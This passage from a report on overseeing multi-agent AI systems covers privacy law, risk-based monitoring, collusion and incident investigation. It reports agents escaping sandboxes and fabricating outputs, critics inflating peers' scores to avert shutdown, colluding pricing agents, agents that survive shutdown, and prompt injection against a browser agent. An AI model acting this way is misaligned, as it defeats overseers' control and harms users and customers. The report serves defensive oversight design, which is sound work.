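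A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. It must collect no more data than it needs, use them only for purposes compatible with the original one, and delete or anonymise them when it no longer needs them. Health data have extra protection, so a deployer that logged the search for a psychiatrist would need a further justification, such as explicit consent. The sister has not consented to anything, so relying on consent alone is risky for a deployer.

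None of this forbids monitoring. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data secure, and checking an agent for leaks is one way to do that. A narrow check on payments would be much easier to justify than archiving every agent's reasoning in case it becomes useful later.

The regulation also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such decisions under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. This rule probably would not cover a monitor that blocked one web search, but it might cover one that closed the account someone uses to run a business.

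European law is stricter than American law, but some websites have broken it by collecting data without consent. Users would find such a breach even harder to notice in an agent's log than on a website.

### Which safeguards would help

Collecting less data is the most reliable safeguard, because nobody can misuse a record that doesn't exist. Chan and colleagues would match the amount of data to the risk of the activity, so an agent trading on financial markets would leave a fuller record than one booking appointments. De Mello Barreto suggests that a compulsory system could scan only for signs of catastrophic misuse that the law defines in advance, with police barred from using the results for anything else. But such a narrow scan could miss new kinds of misconduct. Developers can monitor much more broadly in their own tests, where agents don't usually handle customers' private information.

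Retention limits reduce the risk of reuse, but they can also erase evidence. Deleting everything after 60 days would have destroyed the record of the New South Wales breach before OpenAI found it. Records of a developer's internal tests could reasonably be kept longer than customers' logs. De Mello Barreto would allow specific records to be kept past the normal deletion date under a warrant.

A reader could probably identify the employee from a log even with her name removed, because it would still contain her shifts, her insurer and her sister's address. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing only totals, or using differential privacy, which adds small random errors to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Either method would suit a regulator who wants to know how many agents book medical appointments, but not an investigator who has to connect one trader's accounts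 at several brokers. The US futures regulator collects the names of large traders so that it can make such connections.

Independent custody would take some control away from the deployer. In a data trust, users or their representatives would decide who can use the records. That could stop a company from selling old logs to advertisers, but the deployer would still see the information while its agent worked.

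Access to the remaining records can be limited in both detail and amount. Chan and colleagues describe one arrangement in which an investigator would request particular records and give a compelling reason, and a third party would decide whether to release anyone's identity. If the clinic complained about a fraudulent booking, the investigator might receive the log of that booking but not the employee's other records from that year. As long as the third party sometimes refuses requests, this safeguard does the most to preserve the value of logs.

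Appeals are one way to deal with false alarms. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could request human review when a monitor impedes their agents, and de Mello Barreto would let people sue over improper access to their data. But people can appeal only decisions they know about, so they cannot contest a secret report to the police. An appeal also needs evidence, so a deployer that otherwise deletes everything would have to keep the flagged action and enough context until the time for appeal had passed.

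These measures will do little to reduce self-censorship unless people trust them. The employee can't inspect the deployer's servers, so she would have to rely on outside audits or on penalties large enough to deter the deployer from breaking its promises.

### Could monitoring wrong the AI system?

Some philosophers also ask whether monitoring could harm the AI system itself, a possibility that Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) raise in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) summarises the argument that many practices safety researchers recommend would be ethically troubling if models turned out to have interests. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists surveillance, alongside confinement, modification and shutdown, among the practices that this literature treats as harms at first sight, meaning that strong enough reasons may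 still justify them.

The argument depends on whether AI systems have interests. Chalmers says that few people think current systems have privacy rights, because on the standard view they are not conscious and do not matter for their own sake. He adds that future systems might be conscious and fully rational, and might then have rights similar to people's. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, some respondents said that real goals or desires could be enough, even without consciousness.

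*Against AI Welfare* (2025) rejects the emphasis on a system's potential for suffering and argues that care should go to living beings before AI. This priority would settle most conflicts in practice, since the bakery's staff and customers would come before its agents. But an AI system may still have interests even if people come first, and some ways of protecting it might not disadvantage people at all.

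Even if an AI system had interests, surveillance seems the least convincing of the four harms. People need privacy partly because others can embarrass, blackmail or punish them with what they learn. A monitor that only reads an agent's activations need not change the agent's experience, if it has any. Monitoring may also spare an agent worse treatment, because a deployer that can see what the agent is doing has less reason to confine it or shut it down.

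The experts in the survey disagreed about whether safety and AI welfare conflict. One view was that they tend to, and another was that people will protect AI systems only if doing so also benefits people. On the second view, welfare should advance through safety measures that help both people and AI systems, such as letting AI systems own property and make contracts.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* gives developers a reason to care about model welfare that does not depend on consciousness. If a model has states that work like distress or contentment, those states will affect its behaviour, whatever their moral importance. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* describes one way this could affect oversight. An agent that saw surveillance as a harm might shield other agents from it, and a monitor that held this view could side with the agents it was supposed to check.

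*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges that nobody has established such a link in current models. The closest evidence comes from the critics that inflated their peers' scores, but they were protecting the other agent from shutdown rather than observation, and they protected a human colleague about as much. Researchers could test the idea more directly by asking a critic to report on a peer when the only consequence would be closer monitoring.

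## Designing oversight for systems of many agents

Cost, false alarms and privacy are all reasons not to examine everything that agents do. Designers must then make the unexamined actions harmless in some other way or find someone willing to accept the risk. The main designs differ in how much they rely on monitoring, other safeguards and accepted risk.

| Design | What it watches | What it leaves to trust | Evidence |
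|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools, data and network access | Attempts to go beyond the limits | Everything the agent does within them | A sandbox can contain most coding actions, but OpenAI's agents got round restrictions in 2026 |
| Checks in proportion to risk | All high-risk actions and a sample of the rest | Most low-risk actions | Long use in computer security, little testing on groups of agents |
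| Anti-collusion measures | Patterns among competing agents | Ordinary decisions by single agents | Decades of cartel enforcement among companies, but mostly simulations among agents |
| Shared rules and records | Dealings between different companies' agents | Each company's control of its own agents | Mostly proposals |
| Human approval | Requests that reach a reviewer | Everything else | Reviewers catch less as requests accumulate |

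A company can combine several of these designs, but some require powers that no single company has.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. For each tier, they describe the available controls and who could apply them. They make no policy recommendations, and the Australian government, which paid for the work, has not committed to any of the controls.

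Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as the bakery does with its purchasing and paying agents, so it can impose whatever controls it likes. Reid and colleagues emphasise structured handoffs, in which one agent must fill in a form with fixed fields before another acts. If the purchasing agent just writes "pay the wholesaler for Tuesday", the paying agent has to guess the amount. A form that requires an invoice number, an amount and a delivery record lets the paying agent stop when one is missing.

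An agent's permissions can also change during a task. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking permissions again before every sensitive action.

One proposal is to set a maximum workload for human reviewers. The organisation would track how fast reviewers approve requests and how many planted errors they catch. If the load became too heavy, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This addresses the decline that Anthropic saw among its testers, but it gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive.

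Even an organisation with full control can miss a failure that no single action reveals. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people kept telling them it did not exist. Creating a file is normally harmless, so a monitor that judged each action separately would have had little reason to flag it. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, would have been more useful.

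Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under a common agreement, as the bakery, the wholesaler and the other traders on a marketplace might. Some controls then belong in the contract and others in the marketplace's software. For example, Reid and colleagues imagine an order for 18 units of coffee with the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Both have followed the agreed format, so only a shared definition of the terms would prevent the mistake.

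The operator of a marketplace can also see patterns that its members cannot. Reid and colleagues propose that operators look for prices that move together and pause trading automatically, as stock exchanges do. Reading the sellers' messages might not be enough to detect collusion. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no direct means of communicating. A seller profits when its own agent colludes, so Reid and colleagues want the common agreement to make monitoring compulsory.

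In open environments, agents interact without a common authority. An agent may not know who runs the agent it is dealing with, or whether ten favourable reviews come from ten customers or from one agent using ten names. On Moltbook, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Voluntary standards for identity and reputation would help, but they need an issuer of identities that most participants trust, and none exists yet. Until one does, Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown agent as a possible adversary.

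The framework is more useful for showing where a company's control ends than for showing which controls work. Few of the companies the team consulted in 2026 had deliberately connected agents to one another, and none had done so across several business functions. Most of the controls for the federated and open tiers are therefore preparations for systems that barely exist.

### Restricting agents instead of watching them

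A company that cannot watch an agent closely can still limit the harm the agent could do. It can remove tools the agent does not need, confine it to a sandbox, or let it connect only to approved services. These limits work whatever the agent's motives, and nobody has to read its messages.

The software developer Simon Willison proposed a restriction of this kind in 2023 to deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. His "Dual LLM" pattern uses one language model that reads untrusted text but cannot act, and a second that can act but never sees the text. Ordinary software passes information between them under labels such as "invoice total". If an email to the bakery contains a hidden instruction to pay a new account, the model that reads it has no access to the bank, and the model that arranges payments sees only the label. The pattern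 does not guarantee that the information is right, so the bakery may still pay the wrong amount if the first model misreads the total.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, respond to the argument that restrictions of this kind make monitoring the wrong approach. They say that relying on restrictions alone assumes a designer can predict how agents will fail, while monitoring is meant to catch failures nobody can predict.

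This reply is too strong. A bakery that lets its payment agent send money only to ten registered accounts does not have to foresee why the agent might try an eleventh. The limit blocks the payment whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a misreading or an attempted theft. Some of Srikumar and Nguyen's own examples also support restriction. In one, hidden text on a web page led Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, to go to the user's banking site to extract login details. Comet could not have done this if it had been unable to open banking sites while reading unfamiliar pages.

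Restriction does depend on foresight in other ways. The designer has to know which permissions are dangerous, and an agent may use a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did with their credentials. Some harms consist entirely of permitted actions. A pricing agent has to set prices, so no list of approved tools will stop it from matching a rival's increases. A price cap might, but whoever sets it would need some idea of the competitive price.

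Tight limits also make agents less useful. Reid and colleagues found companies using narrow agents to answer customers' questions from approved documents or to extract information from forms. An agent limited to such tasks cannot negotiate with a new supplier.

Combining restrictions with monitors can reduce the number of actions the monitors have to examine. In Codex, for example, the sandbox leaves only a small share of actions for the automatic reviewer. A monitor that examines fewer harmless actions raises fewer false alarms, and a company can afford a better one.

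### Matching checks to risk

For actions that limits do not cover, Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring in proportion to risk. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs much less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies instead decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

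The main example is a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and other companies would hold some of the data. The bank would also have to pay for AI systems to examine the records and for people to review the alarms.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in a model's outputs, could add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later reduced the extra computing from 23% to about 1%. It now runs a light check on everything and runs the more intensive analysis only on the small share that this check flags. If a bank spent $1 million a year on computing for its agents, the same change would cut the cost of monitoring from $230,000 to about $10,000.

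A bank may not save as much, because the classifiers judge what a model writes, and an agent's long series of actions may be harder to screen at low cost. Any case that the light check misses also never reaches the better check, so the saving is worthwhile only if the light check misses very little.

People's time may be harder to save. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout. This is a reason not to send people every alarm, although the figure does not measure how many real attacks exhausted analysts miss. Reid and colleagues would have automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to do serious harm.

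Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared format for agents' records. Each record would show, for example, which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. The same monitoring software could then work for many companies, and the bakery, the wholesaler and the bank could combine their records after a disputed payment. They would build privacy protections into the format from the start, including limits on access and retention. Agreement across the industry will take time, but a company can start matching its own checks to risk now.

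The idea of recording only a sample comes from computer security, where NetFlow can log, for instance, one packet of network traffic in 1,000. This works well for measuring traffic but poorly for reconstructing an incident. If an incident involves five actions and the log keeps a random 2% of all actions, the chance of keeping all five is about three in a billion. It would be better to sample whole tasks, or to record everything for a limited period and examine only a sample.

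### An example with 100,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, nearly all of them acceptable, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable actions it examines. The company examines every high-risk action and a random sample of the others.

| Risk | Actions | Share examined | Checks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 | 18 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 | 18 |
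| High | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4.6% | 4,600 | 46 |

Examining everything would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. If a person needs a minute to check each one, the sample reduces the daily work from nearly 17 hours to 46 minutes.

In return, the company will miss most isolated abuses in the low-risk group, since it has only a 2% chance of examining any one of them. Repetition improves the odds. If an agent commits the same low-risk abuse 50 times, the chance that the company examines at least one instance is

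1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The monitor must also recognise the abuse it examines. If it misses 17% of bad actions at random, as Anthropic's classifier did, the chance of catching at least one instance falls to about 57%. The agent would have to repeat the abuse 149 times for the monitor to have a 95% chance of even examining an instance. The 2% rate is also close to the threshold below which cheating became profitable in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, so it leaves little margin if the stakes rise.

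If the company instead spread its 4,600 checks evenly, it would have about a 91% chance of examining the repeated low-risk abuse at least once, but it would leave about 954 of the 1,000 high-risk actions unexamined. Concentrating on high-risk actions is sensible only if they really are much more harmful than the others.

The result therefore depends on how well the company sorts actions by risk. If it treats payments above $1,000 as high-risk, an agent could send $5,000 in 50 payments of $100 and face only the 2% checks. A daily spending cap would stop this without more monitoring. Coordinated pricing is harder to deal with, because each price change may be low-risk on its own. The company would have to examine the pattern across price changes as well as the sampled ones.

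### Borrowing from cartel enforcement

Governments have long dealt with companies that collude against their customers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against collusion into five groups and suggests a counterpart to each for AI agents.

| Measure | Among people and companies | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
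| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans from public contracts | Penalties in training, loss of tools, exclusion from a market |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first company to confess | Rewards for the first agent to report |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical searches of bids and prices | Logs, monitoring agents, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, easier entry for new companies | Less information about rivals, different models, changing partners |
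| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate teams to run and check agents, rotation of monitors, staged release |

Leniency works by making the members of a cartel afraid of one another. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar proposal for pricing algorithms. A regulator would promise to repay the first seller to cut its price for the revenue it loses if the others cut theirs to punish it. In theory the regulator never has to pay, because every seller rushes to cut its price first and none is left to punish the others.

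The comparison with people is weaker for identity, because an agent can escape a bad record by taking a new name. Idowu and colleagues ask how much a "Model A" would have to change before it counted as a different agent. Renaming makes leniency less effective as well as bans, because an agent that expects to start afresh has little reason to fear a later penalty.

Blame is harder to assign when agents are copies of the same model. If forty sellers use copies of one model, the copies may all raise prices without any agreement between them. Investigators would have to decide whether the model's developer, the sellers or the marketplace operator was responsible. Agents may also be unable to confess. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent can learn a collusive strategy without representing it as collusion, and would then have nothing to report. Agents that do understand the rules might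 accuse innocent rivals, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

An agent cannot suffer from a fine as a person can, but in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, the simulated firms that paid fines colluded less. Developers can also use penalties in training. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which collusion between learning algorithms fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. But penalizing agents for whatever a detector notices may teach them to evade the detector.

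Most of these difficulties shrink if penalties and rewards apply to companies. A company has assets to lose and cannot change its identity as easily as its software. It could also receive immunity for being the first to report that its own pricing agent had colluded, which would give it a reason to look for collusion. At present, it may profit from not knowing. Small companies that exist only to run one agent could still disappear after an offence, so a marketplace might require a deposit from new members.

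Because agents can be copied, investigators can also rerun their interactions, which they can't do with a meeting between cartel members. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode with the agents' communication removed to see whether the coordination continues. Once a developer has corrected a fault, it can apply the correction to every copy it controls.

Market design may transfer best, because it does not rely on catching or punishing anyone. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and others, which found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and they used different algorithms. Collusion also fell when a third seller joined the DeepSeek market. But each design has side effects. If sellers cannot see one another's prices, they find it harder to coordinate, but buyers may find it harder to compare offers. Restricting messages can make it harder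 for agents to arrange collusion, but also harder to report it.

Idowu and colleagues describe their work as conceptual and did not test the full range of measures. They also warn that operating agents could corrupt the monitoring agents. Rotating the monitors might help, and so might requiring several approvals based on different records, so that one false document is not enough to obtain them all.

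### Legal duties and official guidance

Once it applies, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

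The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, so checks proportionate to risk could probably satisfy it. Having a person click through hundreds of requests might not satisfy it, even if a name appears beside each approval. Srikumar and Nguyen cite this duty as a sign that regulators are relying on monitoring tools that most businesses do not have.

Stopping a system is also more complicated when it has many agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that delegated work to them. They recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every agent below, and that each agent have a time limit in case the signal fails. Article 14 also applies to one high-risk system at a time, so it offers little help with harm that arises between several companies' agents, even if each company can oversee and stop its own.

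The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, deals with agents directly but is voluntary. Under the framework, organisations should start by limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it. They should add oversight by deciding which actions need a person's approval and by testing and monitoring the agent, and they should tell users what it can do. The bakery could follow most of this advice with a short list of approved accounts, a spending cap and a rule that the owner signs any new supply contract.

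### What investigators need

When these measures fail, someone has to find out why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. They divide the causes of AI agent incidents into the system's design, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted.

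Suppose the bakery's paying agent pays an invoice twice. Its software may have hidden the bank's confirmation, which would be a fault in the design. The bank may have limited the number of requests, so the agent could not look up the first payment. Or the agent may have seen the confirmation and misunderstood it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the payment record alone is not enough to identify the cause.

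Ezell and colleagues therefore say that investigators need:

- activity logs, including the user's requests and the agent's chain of thought;
- documents about the system and access to it, covering matters such as its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model;
- information about the tools the agent used, including their faults and security weaknesses.

Public databases of AI incidents usually lack this information because they rely on voluntary or published reports, and companies rarely publish an agent's reasoning or browsing history. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include some of the information and that developers and deployers keep the rest for investigators who request it.

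Investigators should be able to run the system they are studying, because a log cannot show whether an agent would do the same thing again. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the main model involved, so they could not test their explanations on it. A developer that retires a model after a serious incident should at least preserve a copy that investigators can use.

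When several companies are involved, their records must also be compatible. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the log of its own agents' actions, link every agent to a responsible organisation, and store the logs where any later change would be visible. A signature commits the company to its account but does not prove the account is true. Signed logs would not have exposed the false outputs in OpenAI's transcripts, because the agents created those outputs before the log recorded them.

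The AI Act generally requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the New South Wales breach, but not for a hiring bias that takes years to appear. The full reasoning behind each decision may not need to be kept for years. A record of the decisions alone would reveal the bias and expose much less about the applicants.

### Who bears the remaining losses

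In the example with 100,000 actions, the company leaves 95,400 of them unexamined every day. If each extra check cost one cent, including the time people spend on false alarms, the company would save $954 a day by skipping these checks. If the checks would prevent $2,000 of losses a day, examining everything would be worth the money. But if those losses fall on customers and trading partners, the company is still $954 a day better off without the checks.

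The party that chooses how much to check should therefore pay for most of the losses that the checks fail to prevent. It would then have a reason to raise the 2% rate if abuse became common, and to lower it if the checks found nothing. It could also choose a spending cap or a narrower set of tools if that were cheaper than monitoring. False alarms need similar treatment. A supplier loses money too when the company wrongly holds its payment for a week, and the company will take more care over its alarms if it has to compensate the supplier.

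Under federated governance, the parties can agree in advance how to divide these losses. Reid and colleagues suggest naming an arbitrator, defining what counts as evidence and allowing a period in which either side can cancel a large deal. A one-day delay before payment would let the bakery recover its money if the purchasing agent had ordered 18 crates instead of 18 bags, but the wholesaler would have to wait longer to be paid.

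In open environments there may be nobody to sue. If a supplier's agent disappears with a bakery's deposit, the bakery will probably have to absorb the loss, so it should risk no more with an unknown agent than it can afford to lose. Small businesses can't survive as many of these losses as large companies can, which may push them towards marketplaces that offer guarantees.

Contracts do not protect people who are not party to them. When pricing agents collude, the bakery's customers pay more for bread, although they never agreed to the marketplace's rules and may never learn what happened. A competition authority can act for them, but it needs the marketplace's data. Reid and colleagues also point out that some harms arise from many reasonable actions, with no decisive culprit. A marketplace could pay for such harms from a fund that every member contributes to, though each member would then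 have less reason to prevent them.
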